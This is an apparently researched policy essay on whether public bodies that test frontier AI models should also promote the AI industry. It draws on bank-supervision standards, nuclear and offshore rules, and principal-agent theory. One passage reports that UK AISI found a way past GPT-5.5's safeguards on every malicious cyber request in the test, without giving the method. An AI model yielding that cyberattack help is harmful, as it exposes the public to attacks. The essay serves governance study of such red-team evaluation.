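# Separating supervisory powers from promotional mandates in agencies overseeing AI

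## What it means for one body to promote and supervise an industry

Governments tend to want an industry to grow, hire people and sell abroad, but they also want its products not to hurt anyone. Quite often they have made the same public body responsible for both promoting and supervising an industry. Some bank supervisors have a legal duty to develop the financial sector as well as to keep banks sound, and the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors until Congress abolished it in the 1970s. Since 2023 several governments have also set up bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangers, and the American and British ones belong to departments that also want the AI industry to grow. In older industries a common remedy has been to move supervision to a different body.

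Suppose a minister has told a public body to advance the country's AI companies, and one of them sends the body a new model to test. Six days before the launch, the testers find a simple way to make the model help with cyberattacks, which it should refuse to do. The company thinks a proper fix will take a month, and a foreign competitor is launching in two weeks. The head of the body can press for a delay, warn the public, tell the company privately and let the launch go ahead, or decide that the finding is preliminary and needs more work. The last two options can appeal even to an honest official, because a delay would certainly hurt a company that the body has a duty to help, while the harm from launching may never happen.

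That case is invented, but the testers' discovery is realistic. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, took six hours to develop a method that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber request in the test. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked. Nothing in the reporting suggests that a wish to help the industry affected the institute's handling of this, but the example shows that an evaluator can find a serious weakness and still not know whether the company has fixed it.

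### Powers, duties and which duty wins

A *supervisory power* is legal authority to inspect a firm, demand information from it, and order or punish it. An agency that has only expertise and a good relationship with the firm has no supervisory power, because it can't compel the firm to cooperate if the firm refuses.

A *promotional mandate* is a duty, set by law or ministerial instruction, to help an industry grow, compete or export. The instruction can be informal. When US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed his department's AI testing centre in June 2025, he combined promotion with supervision by announcing that it would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure, as quoted in FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. The centre also received a directive to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology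 by foreign governments, a task closer to trade advocacy than to testing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

Banking has the most developed vocabulary for describing these combined roles. *The universe of supervisory mandates* (Kirakul, Yong and Zamil, 2021), a study for the Bank for International Settlements' Financial Stability Institute, sorts the extra duties of bank supervisors into two groups. One is oversight, such as managing crises and fighting money laundering, and the other is promotion and development, such as encouraging competition and financial technology or building up the country as a financial centre. The Monetary Authority of Singapore reported legal duties to develop the financial sector and the financial centre alongside its duty to keep banks safe.

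The conflict can arise even when no one asks for leniency. A supervisor who wants more competition may lower the barriers to entry. Some of the new banks may then pursue aggressive strategies, and lending standards may slip across the market. Promotion can also do damage just by using up staff, as Kirakul and colleagues also mention. But they find possible conflicts among the oversight duties themselves. For example, a large fine for mistreating customers could, in theory, weaken the bank that pays it. So a body with no promotional mandate would still face trade-offs.

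When a body's duties conflict, the one that prevails is its *primary mandate*. Sometimes a statute specifies which duty prevails. Often it does not, and the primary mandate shows only in what the body does when serving one duty would seriously set back the other. A body's stated priority can therefore be safety while its actual priority is growth, or the reverse.

A body can sincerely believe that safety and growth go together in the long run and still have to choose between them when a product is about to launch. Some officials deny that there is much of a conflict. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, as the American centre was then called, said in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024), an interview at the Washington think tank CSIS, "Safety promotes trust, which promotes adoption, which drives innovation". This is plausible for an industry over ten years,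 because few people will buy a product that they expect to fail dangerously, and one bad accident can set back every firm. It is much less helpful when a launch is a few days away, because the gain in trust from a delay spreads slowly across the whole industry, whereas the loss falls on one company immediately.

### Three kinds of independence

People who call for an "independent" supervisor may mean any of three things, and a body can have one without the others.

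*Political independence* is protection from ministers' interference in appointments, rule-making and budget. Freedom from industry influence means avoiding *regulatory capture*, a supervisor's drift towards serving the firms it supervises. Capture can come through money, the hope of a later job, or reliance on the firms for information. Freedom from a competing duty means having no promotional mandate. Such a mandate creates a conflict within the body's own instructions, even without pressure from ministers or firms.

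A proposal for American AI testing illustrates the difference between independence from industry and independence from government. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests that government-sponsored research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should act as outside assessors. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they do not rely on money from the developers whose models they would assess. But the same agreements make them depend on the government departments that sponsor them, so they would have much less freedom from government than from industry.

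Political pressure does not always favour industry, either. In June 2026 White House officials told the US centre, CAISI (since renamed CAISSI), to stop publishing its assessments of models. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, in the Hindustan Times, reports that these officials were in the camp that wanted to give security more weight, and that OpenAI was among those who defended the centre. The motives are uncertain because these are anonymous accounts of a bureaucratic quarrel. If they are roughly right, the centre lost some of its political independence for reasons that had little to do with promoting AI companies, and removing its promotional mandate would not have helped.

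Conversely, a legislature could create a supervisor whose head no minister can dismiss and give it a statutory duty to make the national industry competitive. Ministers could not pressure such a body, but its own statute would create a conflict between promoting the industry and supervising it.

Under current US policy, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for designating a model as needing special treatment and decides which models meet it. Liu's main complaint is that this leaves nobody outside to catch mistakes. The worry is reasonable, but it concerns checking one's own work rather than promoting an industry.

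### Three remedies

Remedies for a competing duty differ in how much they change the organisation. *Structural separation* places supervision and promotion in different organisations with different heads and budgets. *Internal separation* keeps both duties in one organisation but divides staff, reporting lines or decisions between them. *Ranked mandates* leave the organisation unchanged and add a rule for which duty takes priority when the two conflict.

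| Remedy | Staff | Budget | Final decision in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural separation | Two workforces under two heads | Two budgets | The head of the supervisory body, who has no duty to promote |
| Internal separation | Separate teams or reporting lines, one employer | Usually one budget, perhaps with a protected share for supervision | The common head, unless the rules reserve the decision for the supervisory side |
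| Ranked mandates | No change | No change | The same head as before, now with a duty to put one aim first |

In the invented case, structural separation would take the decision away from the official who has to answer for the success of national companies. The promotional body could still complain to ministers, but it would have to do so from outside, and both positions would be on record, whereas a single body might have reached a quiet compromise. Internal separation would protect the testers while they do their work and write it up, but it would protect the decision only if the common head had no right to overrule them, a detail that an organisation chart can easily omit.

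Ranked mandates look like the weakest of these remedies, since the same people keep the same jobs, but they do give the agency's head a stated priority to cite. Kirakul and colleagues recommend putting the soundness of banks first, partly because it helps supervisors resist development goals that national governments champion. They also recommend separate governance structures for different objectives, so the two remedies can be combined. How much a ranking achieves presumably depends on whether anyone can tell when the head has ignored it. She could always avoid applying it by saying that the evidence of danger was not yet strong enough.

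Whether one body holds both duties also depends on where its boundary is drawn. The US centre sits inside a standards institute, which is part of the Commerce Department. One draft bill would take the centre out of the institute but leave it in the department, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, while some lawmakers have considered moving it to another department because Commerce's main mission is economic growth. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Secretary would still oversee both promotion and supervision.

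### How an evaluation works

All this assumes that the agencies supervise the industry. That is less obvious with AI than with banks, because most of the public bodies in question do something narrower. They evaluate frontier models, which are the AI models at or near the highest level of general capability at their time. A *pre-deployment evaluation* tests such a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release.

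The evaluator first needs access to the model, and usually gets it by agreement. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and explained that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions help the evaluator distinguish what the model can do without safeguards from how well the safeguards work. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for a voluntary scheme in which the government would have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners.

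Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists the kinds of testing these institutes do: automated tests of capability, attempts by experts to provoke harmful behaviour (red-teaming), studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and tests of models that act with some autonomy. One recent automated test consists of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad ends. The US centre developed it with Scale AI, which ran it on roughly 30 models. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the models were generally right about half the time, and the best about two-thirds of the time. Models that recognised a question as possibly dangerous still answered it in most cases. The questions have to stay private, since a developer could otherwise train a model on them and the scores would mean little.

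The evaluator next reports its findings to the developer, other parts of government and sometimes the public. It is easy to read too much into such a report. Kore and Dhawan point out that UK AISI does not certify any model as safe, and a worrying result does not necessarily mean that the public is in danger. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute stressed that its capability tests of GPT-5.5 took place under controlled conditions and did not necessarily reflect what ordinary users could get from the model.

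Finally, somebody has to use the evaluator's report. The developer may strengthen its safeguards, delay the launch, or do nothing. Another agency may act on the findings if it has the authority. Evaluation differs from supervision at this step because the evaluator can generally only advise.

### Evaluating without supervising

Kelly said in 2024 that her institute was "not a regulatory organization", which she presented as an advantage because it let the institute stay nimble and work across government. She had a point, since a company may be more willing to hand over an unreleased model with its safeguards off to a body that cannot fine it. But the company can also decline. Transformer reports that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally obliged to listen to the US centre, and that UK AISI also lacks direct regulatory powers. The main exception is the EU AI Office,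 the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, which has both evaluation and enforcement staff.

The White House order explicitly keeps the American arrangement voluntary, since it authorises no mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Yet the US government can stop a release when it wants to. On 12 June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company disabled them for all users, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. The Commerce Department held the legal power. Its testing centre seems to have examined one of the models days earlier, but the findings had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the full launch of GPT-5.6 merely because the government asked, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers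 public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*. So companies don't necessarily feel free to ignore officials who lack legal power, but without that power the outcome depends on who is asking and how worried the company is about refusing.

This makes separation, the usual remedy, harder to apply. When a legislature separates a bank supervisor from a promoter, it moves identifiable powers to inspect, demand documents and impose penalties. An AI institute may have no such powers, only a task, a budget and, if ministers allow it, a right to publish. If a government moved all of these to a new body with no promotional mandate, companies would be as legally free to ignore it as they were to ignore the institute.

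The right to publish may be the most valuable of the three. An evaluator that cannot order a delay can at least make a launch embarrassing, and customers and legislators can respond to a published warning even if the company won't. But the right is also fragile. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November 2026, describes a centre that had stopped publishing its research and whose officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Moving such a centre out of an agency that promotes the industry would help little if its new overseers could silence it just as easily.

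There are therefore two questions, and they draw on different evidence. The first is whether supervision improves when governments withdraw supervisory powers from bodies that also promote an industry. The evidence on this must come mostly from banking, nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, so the second question is whether the answer also applies to AI bodies that test models but mostly cannot compel anyone to do anything.

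## What theory predicts about combining or splitting the two duties

Taking supervision away from a promotional body should help if the promotional duty distorts safety decisions, but hurt if the new supervisor knows less than the old one. Economists have modelled both effects, though mostly for salespeople, building contractors and central banks. Their models do not describe a body that both promotes an industry and judges its products, so applying them here takes care.

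### What a biased body gets wrong

In an invented example, a body has to decide whether to delay a product that may have a dangerous flaw. If it delays the product, the industry loses 10 and the firm has time to fix any flaw. If the firm releases a flawed product, the public loses 200. If p is the chance of a flaw, the expected loss from release is 200p. A body that gives equal weight to the industry's losses and the public's should therefore delay whenever 200p is more than 10, that is, when p is above 5%.

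Now suppose a promotional mandate leads the head of the body to count the industry's loss twice. She treats a delay as costing 20, so she delays only when p is above 10%. For a product with an 8% risk, the expected harm is 16 and a delay would cost 10, so the delay is worthwhile. She releases the product anyway because she compares 16 with 20.

When the risk is above 10% or below 5%, she makes the same decision as an unbiased head would. Her bias changes her decision only when the risk is between those levels, which is also where an outsider would find it hardest to show that she was wrong.

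A supervisor with no promotional duty may instead be too cautious. If he gives the industry's loss from delay only half its weight, he will delay any product with a risk above 2.5%. Delaying a product with a 3% risk would then impose a loss of 10 to avoid an expected harm of 6. With these numbers, the lenient head's worst mistake causes a net loss of nearly 10 and the cautious head's nearly 5, but other weights would give a different comparison. Splitting the duties removes one reason for bias but doesn't guarantee that the new supervisor will weigh harm and delay correctly.

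### Why the measurable duty tends to win

The double weight is only an assumption so far. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, offer a reason for it that doesn't depend on corruption or pressure from ministers. In their model, an employer gives one worker several tasks. Here the employer is a legislature and the worker is the head of an agency, who puts effort t₁ into promotion and t₂ into supervision. The legislature can't see the effort, only a noisy measure of the results, and it pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of measured result. The agency head dislikes risk, so a noisy measure makes a high α expensive.

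If the tasks do not compete for the worker's effort, and the errors in measuring them are unrelated, the employer can set the reward rate for each task separately. The best rate is α = B / (1 + rCσ²), where B is the value of a little more effort on the task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, C is how steeply the cost of effort climbs, and σ² is the noise in the measure. A task that is hard to measure should carry a weak reward, but that does not justify weakening the reward for the other task.

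The prediction changes when both tasks draw on a single pool of effort, so that an hour on one makes the worker less willing to give an hour to the other. He will then work on both only if both pay the same at the margin, α₁ = α₂. If nobody can measure supervision at all, α₂ is zero, and any positive α₁ draws all his effort into promotion. An employer who can't do without supervision therefore does best to set α₁ to zero as well and pay a flat salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a home renovation where nobody can measure the builder's attention to detail but anyone can see whether he finishes on time. The result holds even if the builder doesn't mind risk. It assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks, which seems plausible for most civil servants.

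Promotion is usually the easier of the two duties to measure, since officials can count new firms, investment and exports. Good supervision largely prevents accidents, and no one knows how many there would have been without it. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, adds that having many goals doesn't in itself prevent a government from rewarding an agency for its results. The government could reward a weighted mix of results if it could measure each one and state the weights. Often it can do neither, and since many agencies are the only ones doing their job, the government has no similar agency to compare them with.

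Civil servants rarely earn commission, but as Tirole points out, they do care about promotion, re-election and later jobs in the private sector. They build careers around a mission, which may not be the one that serves the public best, and balancing several missions carefully may not be in their interest. If a minister notices the agency head who landed a large investment but never hears about the one who caught a flaw, the effect is much like paying agency heads a commission on investment.

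The same thing can happen without any promotional mandate. *Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015), a review of research on how governments organise regulators, describes how the US workplace safety regulator has traditionally spent much more time on rules against accidents than on rules about long-term health risks, because accidents are easier to identify. Both duties protect workers, so separating promotion from supervision would not have helped.

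The multitask model also bears on the claim that safety and growth support each other. When the second task can't be measured, the best reward for the first rises and falls with B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂). B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task, C₁₂ is how much work on one raises the cost of work on the other, and C₂₂ is how steeply the cost of the second task rises with effort. If the tasks compete for effort, C₁₂ is positive and the reward for the measurable task should be lower. It can be negative, which here would mean penalising promotional success.

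The expression has no term for whether the *results* of the two tasks reinforce each other. Elizabeth Kelly's argument that safety builds trust and trust drives adoption is about results, so even if it is right, the head of a combined body would still have a reason to neglect testing. A negative C₁₂ would help, since it would mean that doing the safety work made the promotional work easier for the same people.

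### Dividing the work, or ranking it

Holmstrom and Milgrom also ask how an employer should divide many small tasks between two equally able workers. They find that each task should have one responsible person, with one worker getting the tasks that are easy to measure and the other getting those that are hard to measure. The first worker has strong incentives, while the second has weaker ones and a lighter workload. This looks a lot like structural separation, with a promoter who works to targets and a supervisor who has none. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that employers have less freedom to group tasks than they do in the model. An employer can't assign "speed" to one machine operator and "quality" to another when both depend on how the same person runs the same machine.

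They also study when an employer should forbid staff to do private business at work. The employer should forbid more of it when performance in the main job is hard to measure. She may even forbid a more valuable activity while allowing a less valuable one, if the more valuable one would distract staff too much from the job. By analogy, a legislature could think promotion extremely worthwhile and still be right to keep it away from the supervisor.

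Ranking the mandates addresses a somewhat different problem, which is confusion among staff. Carrigan and Poole describe how staff with several goals spend time working out which ones matter, and how colleagues in the same situation decide differently. The former US immigration service, for instance, had to find and remove illegal immigrants while easing the entry of farm workers employers needed, and morale suffered. The review links this confusion to Carrigan's finding that US regulators with non-regulatory duties do worse on average at meeting their goals. A clear ranking should reduce the confusion, but it doesn't make supervision any easier to measure, so staff still have a reason to favour the measurable duty.

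A ranking can also put the wrong duty first. The US Forest Service has to protect soil, water and wildlife and also produce timber. According to Carrigan and Poole, it has traditionally put timber first and used hiring, training and the rotation of rangers to enforce that priority. Its scattered rangers made fairly consistent decisions as a result, which was an achievement for an organisation of that kind, but the consistency came from making production the primary mandate.

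### Private deals and rival investigators

A supervisor can also go easy on a firm because the firm has something to offer. Tirole traces regulatory capture to officials knowing more than the politicians above them, which lets them slant their reports to favour an interest group. In the invented example, a firm that avoids a delay saves 10. If only one official knows about the flaw, the firm would be willing to give up to 10 for his silence, perhaps as a future job. If a second official, whom the firm cannot influence, has an even chance of finding the same flaw, the first official's silence is worth only 5 to the firm.

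In a 1999 paper, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort argued that splitting regulators makes collusion harder. Their argument assumes that some regulators will serve themselves if they can, and that each regulator in a divided system holds only part of the information about the firm. Each one then has less room for a private deal than a single regulator who holds all of it.

However, this is an argument for having more than one *supervisor*, and removing a supervisor's promotional duty doesn't create a second one. If a government moves all supervision to a new body, firms still have only one set of officials to win over, and the remaining promotional body has little reason to expose a flaw that the supervisor has kept quiet about. The collusion model therefore gives only weak support to separating supervision from promotion.

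Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, give a reason for splitting the duties that fits better. Suppose a decision-maker needs evidence for and against a proposal, finding it takes effort, and she can reward her investigators only according to what she finally decides. If she sends one person to look for both kinds of evidence and he finds a serious danger, any benefit he then discovers can only cancel out his first finding. She would keep things as they were and reward him as if he had found nothing, so he has reason to stop looking or to hide the second finding. If she instead hires two people and each gains when his own side wins, both have a reason to keep looking.

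The model predicts that a separate promoter and supervisor will together produce better evidence than one body told to be balanced. Tirole had earlier used the same idea to explain why governments have specialised ministries with opposed outlooks. *Partisan Advocates*, a later extension of the model, concludes that partisans also cost less to hire than impartial experts.

Advocacy works best when both sides can find the relevant facts, and it is doubtful that the supervisor can when the firm owns the product and trusts the promoter. The model also requires someone other than the advocates to make the decision. Under structural separation, the supervisor normally both investigates and decides, which makes it advocate and judge. The model therefore supports independent investigation followed by a decision at a higher level.

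Firms may also behave differently depending on who judges them. *The Perils of Friendly Oversight* (Gerardi, Monzon and Grillo) studies politicians who draft reforms and an outside authority that approves or rejects them. It shows that a reform can be less likely to be approved when the authority favours it, provided that the politician is easy to motivate to work on the draft and the status quo is not too attractive. Presumably the politician puts less work into a proposal that the authority already favours. A firm that expects its supervisor to want a product launched might likewise do less safety testing, and the supervisor would then receive worse products as well as judge them more leniently.

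### What a split can lose

A body that promotes an industry hears about new products early and gets to know the engineers who make them. Carrigan and Poole see such information sharing as the main benefit of combining missions, which they say also reduces duplication and fights over territory. They quote Ben Bernanke, then chair of the US Federal Reserve, who told Congress in 2010 that the Fed's central banking work improved its supervision of banks, and vice versa. He was defending his own institution's powers, but his point is reasonable. If only a few people understand a technology, separate agencies will also compete to hire them, and the one with the less exciting work may lose.

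Another argument for combining the two duties is that it may curb excessive caution. The public and the press will blame the head of a purely supervisory body for accidents but will hardly notice a useful product that arrived a year late, so he may become overcautious, like the official in the invented example. The head of a combined body has to answer for the late product as well.

Combining the two duties makes more depend on a single appointment, so how much a government gains from it probably depends on whom it appoints. Laffont (2013) explains in *Multiregulation and Development* that if decision-makers are chosen at random, centralising decisions leaves average results unchanged but makes them more variable. If the government can choose its single decision-maker well, centralisation has the advantage.

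An agency that keeps both duties but separates them internally may still lose the benefits of combining them. According to Carrigan and Poole, even informal divisions, such as separate offices or incompatible computer systems, can stop staff from sharing what they know. They also cite a study of a reorganisation at the US State Department, where groups of staff came to resent each other partly because the department appraised them under different systems.

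*Unification versus Separation of Regulatory Institutions* (Foarta and Sugaya, 2017) finds that sharing information between institutions can weaken the regulator's own effort. In its leading example, a bank supervisor works to prevent a crisis, and an overseer, the central bank, can step in before one occurs. The supervisor chooses effort e, which gives a probability q(e) of a good outcome. Stepping in costs C₁, and a crisis costs a larger amount, C₂. If the two institutions are separate, the overseer gets no warning signal and, under the model's assumptions, never steps in. If they are unified, the overseer receives a signal that is wrong with probability ε and steps in whenever the signal is bad.

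The supervisor cares about his reputation, which improves only if the outcome is good and nobody intervenes. When the institutions are separate, he works until the extra chance of a good outcome equals the extra cost of effort, or q′(e) = c′(e). When they are unified, the condition becomes (1 − ε)q′(e) = c′(e), where ε is the chance that the signal is wrong. If the signal is wrong 20% of the time, false alarms remove a fifth of the reward for good work, so he puts in less effort. Unification is more costly than separation when the signal is noisy enough and intervention costs enough relative to a crisis. This result depends on the overseer being unable to commit to ignoring a bad signal; if she could, unification would never do worse.

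Foarta and Sugaya then repeat the game over many periods. Once an overseer has stepped in, nobody finds out what would have happened otherwise, so the public learns less about how good the supervisor is. That knowledge is most useful when his reputation is middling. In their numerical example, false alarms follow 20% of good outcomes and a crisis costs 1.56 times as much as stepping in. Unification is better in any single period, whatever the supervisor's reputation. But if he has a run of good results over many periods, the best arrangement changes from unified to separate and back to unified. They suggest this could help explain why Britain took bank supervision away from the Bank of England in the late 1990s and returned it in 2013.

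In this model, the supervisor's work and the overseer's intervention both serve to prevent a crisis. No one has a duty to help the banks grow, so the model cannot show whether a promotional duty biases decisions. However, it shows that a split may reduce what a supervisor knows by less than one might expect, because a supervisor who cannot rely on someone else to catch his mistakes has more reason to investigate carefully.

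### How much information a split can afford to lose

To extend the invented example to both sides of the trade-off, suppose that a combined body has good access and good staff, so it finds 80% of dangerous flaws, but it acts on only half of those it finds. It therefore stops 40% of all dangerous flaws. A separate supervisor that acts on every flaw it finds would do worse only if it found fewer than 40%, which is half the combined body's detection rate.

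Let *d* be the share of flaws that a body finds and *a* the share of those that it acts on. The body stops *d* × *a* of all flaws, so a split helps if it raises this product. Whether it does depends on how biased the combined body was. If that body had found 80% of flaws and acted on 90% of those, it would have stopped 72% of all flaws. A separate supervisor that found only 60% would stop fewer, even if it acted on all of them. For a body that can only advise, as is the case for most AI evaluators, *a* also depends on what the firm decides to do.

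A supervisor with less information may also delay more sound products. Each needless delay costs 10, while stopping a real flaw saves 190, which is the harm of 200 minus the cost of the delay. If 10 products out of 100 have a flaw, the combined body stops 4 of them, and a separate supervisor who finds 60% stops 6. Stopping the two extra flaws saves 380, so the separate supervisor would lose this advantage by making 38 more needless delays than the combined body. In an industry where accidents do less harm or delays cost more, fewer needless delays would cancel the advantage.

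The theory doesn't give values for d or a. The bias is particularly hard to observe because a combined body has no reason to disclose the flaws it found but chose to accept.

### Moving the conflict up to the minister

A separate supervisor still belongs to a government that wants the industry to grow. Carrigan and Poole note that units tend to have fewer missions as one moves down from ministry to agency to division, and that almost all ministries have mandates that compete with their regulatory functions. Splitting the duties between two agencies therefore often moves the conflict to whoever oversees both.

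Suppose the minister counts the industry's loss twice. When the separate supervisor wants to delay the product with the 8% risk, she will want to overrule him for the same reason that the head of the combined body released it. If she can't overrule him, she may be able to cut his budget or appoint a more lenient successor. If she can do any of these things quietly, separation has changed little except which official makes the decision.

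It gives her better information if the advocacy model is right, because she now hears the case for delay from someone with every reason to make it well. But she can still ignore that case with few consequences unless the supervisor has enough political independence to publish his objection or make the decision himself.

Tirole describes how conflict between ministries can be useful. A state-owned company often answers to a "spending ministry" that is rather soft on it, but if the company runs up a large deficit, the finance ministry takes over. The company behaves better because it fears the stricter ministry. By the same logic, a friendly promoter could handle an industry's ordinary business if control passed to a strict supervisor once tests found a serious danger. But firms would have little to fear if the promoter decided when a danger was serious enough to transfer control, or if the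 minister could delay the transfer.

A lighter version leaves the decision with the agency but requires it to get an outside opinion. Carrigan and Poole give the example of the US Endangered Species Act, under which an agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service before doing anything that might harm an endangered species, and the service gives its opinion on whether the action would do harm. An agency whose main job is to lease land for drilling can keep that job but must hear from specialists whose job is to protect the animals.

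## International standards on separation, and surveys of what countries do

Governments have tried versions of all these arrangements. Banking, nuclear power and offshore oil each have an international standard on which ones are acceptable. The standards differ on whether promotion must move to another organisation or can stay with the supervisor as long as safety comes first.

### The rule for bank supervisors

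The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, publishes Core Principles that the IMF and the World Bank use to assess how countries supervise their banks. The edition in force when the 2008 financial crisis began already ruled out government or industry interference that compromised the supervisor, and it allowed a government to remove the supervisor's head only for reasons set out in law. Its only requirement on competing duties was that a supervisor's objectives be clear and public. A supervisor with publicly stated duties to keep banks safe and to attract them from abroad could have complied.

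Reviews after the crisis criticized this. According to Kirakul and colleagues, the IMF argued that a clear safety mandate makes supervisors more willing to act early. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, observed that even clearly stated duties can conflict with the basic work of supervision or draw attention away from it. The Basel Committee then drafted a new criterion. In the BIS's *Comparison between the 2006 and 2011 versions of the Core Principles*, the 2006 entry for this criterion reads "No text".

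The Basel Committee's *Core principles for effective banking supervision* (2012) makes the safety and soundness of banks the primary objective of supervision. Any broader duties must be "subordinate to the primary objective" and must not conflict with it. This requirement is one of 34 essential criteria added in the 2012 revision, and a country has to meet it to count as fully compliant.

The current text, the Basel Committee's *The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (2024), has the same wording as the 2011 draft. The Basel Committee says supervisors and central bankers from more than 90 jurisdictions endorsed the 2024 edition. The IMF's *2024 Revised Basel Core Principles for Effective Banking Supervision* explains that the changes to this principle were about other matters, mainly supervisors' access to information and their oversight of whole banking groups.

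The first half of the rule ranks a supervisor's duties, which is useful only if they can conflict, yet the second half seems to forbid any duty that conflicts with safety. Read strictly, the rule would exclude most promotional mandates, since almost any of them will conflict with safety at some point. Kirakul and colleagues read it more loosely. In their view, safety comes first and gets more attention and resources, but a supervisor may still pursue other objectives. On that reading, the standard requires mandates to be ranked but lets each country decide whether to separate them structurally.

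### Nuclear power, offshore oil and regulators in general

The nuclear standard is stricter. Under Article 8 of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, governments must effectively separate the functions of the nuclear regulator from those of any other body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. A statute that gave the regulator both roles but ranked promotion second would not be enough. But the article requires only that functions be separated and does not specify how far apart the organisations must be, so a regulator and a promotional agency could presumably still answer to the same minister.

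The EU's offshore safety directive (2013/30/EU), which followed the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, comes closest to demanding separate organisations. Article 8 requires the authority that supervises safety to be independent of the state's work on developing offshore resources, licensing operators and collecting revenue from them. A country with fewer than six normally staffed installations may keep these functions in one organisation, probably because a separate authority for so few would be expensive, but it must still prevent conflicts of interest between them.

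The OECD's 2014 principles on the governance of regulators apply to all industries and are not legally binding. Under the principle on role clarity, a regulator should have potentially conflicting functions only if combining them brings a clear public benefit and the risk of conflict is manageable. A government that follows this advice has to justify a combined body before creating one, whereas the Basel rule allows one without such justification, provided that the law puts safety first.

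### What bank supervisors have to do besides supervise

The most careful counts of supervisors' objectives come from banking. Kirakul and colleagues surveyed bank supervisors in 27 jurisdictions. Thirteen of the supervisors were central banks and 14 were stand-alone bodies. All had a legal duty to keep banks safe and sound, 25 had five or more other objectives, and 17 had ten or more. The European Central Bank reported only one other objective, financial stability. The Reserve Bank of India reported all 13 on the list and said that every one was statutory, but it considers its main duty, safety and soundness, to be implied by its legislation even where the law does not mention it.

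Kirakul and colleagues class five of the 13 objectives as oversight: financial stability, crisis management, consumer protection, fighting money laundering, and resolution (winding up a failing bank in an orderly way). They class another seven as promotional or developmental: developing the financial sector, promoting the country as a financial centre, encouraging competition, efficiency and financial technology, bringing more people into the banking system, and teaching the public about finance. Climate change could go in either group, because a supervisor may examine banks' exposure to climate risk or encourage green lending. At least 20 of the 27 supervisors had four or more promotional objectives.

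Not all of these duties are a strong reason to separate promotion from supervision. Teaching people how interest works is unlikely to make a supervisor lenient, although it does take up staff time. Promoting a financial centre is more troubling. Kirakul and colleagues warn that a supervisor could attract foreign banks by lowering its requirements or watching banks less closely. This duty is also the most similar to helping a country's AI companies compete abroad. Seven supervisors reported having it, four of them by statute. It was more common in advanced economies (five of 15) than in emerging and developing ones (two of 12), whereas most other promotional duties were more common in emerging and developing economies.

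About half of the supervisors acknowledged that their duties could conflict, though some with the same duties gave different answers. The conflicts they cited most often involved resolution, the treatment of customers, and competition, two of which are oversight duties. For example, supervisors may hesitate to close a bank because its failure will reflect badly on them, while the officials responsible for winding it up want to act before it loses all its value.

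Few supervisors mentioned a conflict between safety and developing the financial sector, but assessors from the IMF and the World Bank warned that a supervisor with a development duty might delay corrective action against a bank. Kirakul and colleagues agree with the assessors. They regard promotion and safety as inherently in conflict, because promotion involves taking risks and safety involves limiting them, and they cite a document by Singapore's supervisor in support. They also point to the American subprime mortgage crisis as an example of what can happen when lending standards are loosened to bring more people into the market.

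The supervisors' silence on this is hard to interpret. They know their own work better than a visiting assessor does, and development duties may rarely cause trouble. But a supervisor that said it had gone easy on banks to promote growth would be admitting a failure, so a questionnaire is unlikely to uncover many cases.

### Ranking the duties and dividing the staff

Only nine of the 27 supervisors had a ranking of their mandates. The ranking was set in law for seven of these supervisors and by other means, such as published strategic goals, for the other two. Ranking should be most useful to supervisors with many statutory mandates, but only five of the 18 with more than five had one.

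Some of the rankings are also weaker than others. The order is fairly clear for Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which has a primary objective of keeping firms safe and a secondary one of facilitating competition that applies only "so far as is reasonably possible". Singapore's statute puts financial stability and "a sound and reputable financial centre" above development, but the top objective still includes having a financial centre. Australia's law requires the supervisor to balance safety against efficiency, competition and two related aims, and to promote stability in doing so. Kirakul and colleagues count this as a ranking too. The Australian supervisor treats safety and stability as its primary objectives, and when it proposes a policy it publishes an assessment of the effects on all of these aims, so outsiders can at least see how it weighed them.

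Putting safety first also does not solve the measurement problem from the multitask model. Kirakul and colleagues found that legislation does not clearly define "safety and soundness". They contrast this with controlling inflation, where anyone can compare the result with the central bank's target. They add that supervisors who disagree about what counts as safe may be less willing to act early.

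The most common way of limiting conflicts was to divide the work inside the authority. Kirakul and colleagues call this structural separation, but it is a form of internal separation because supervisors and promoters still have the same employer. At the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the groups that promote the financial centre and financial technology report to one deputy managing director, and the supervisors report to another. Hong Kong's office for encouraging financial technology also has a separate reporting line from the departments that oversee banks. In France, one unit helps new technology firms complete their licence applications, and another department decides whether to approve the applications.

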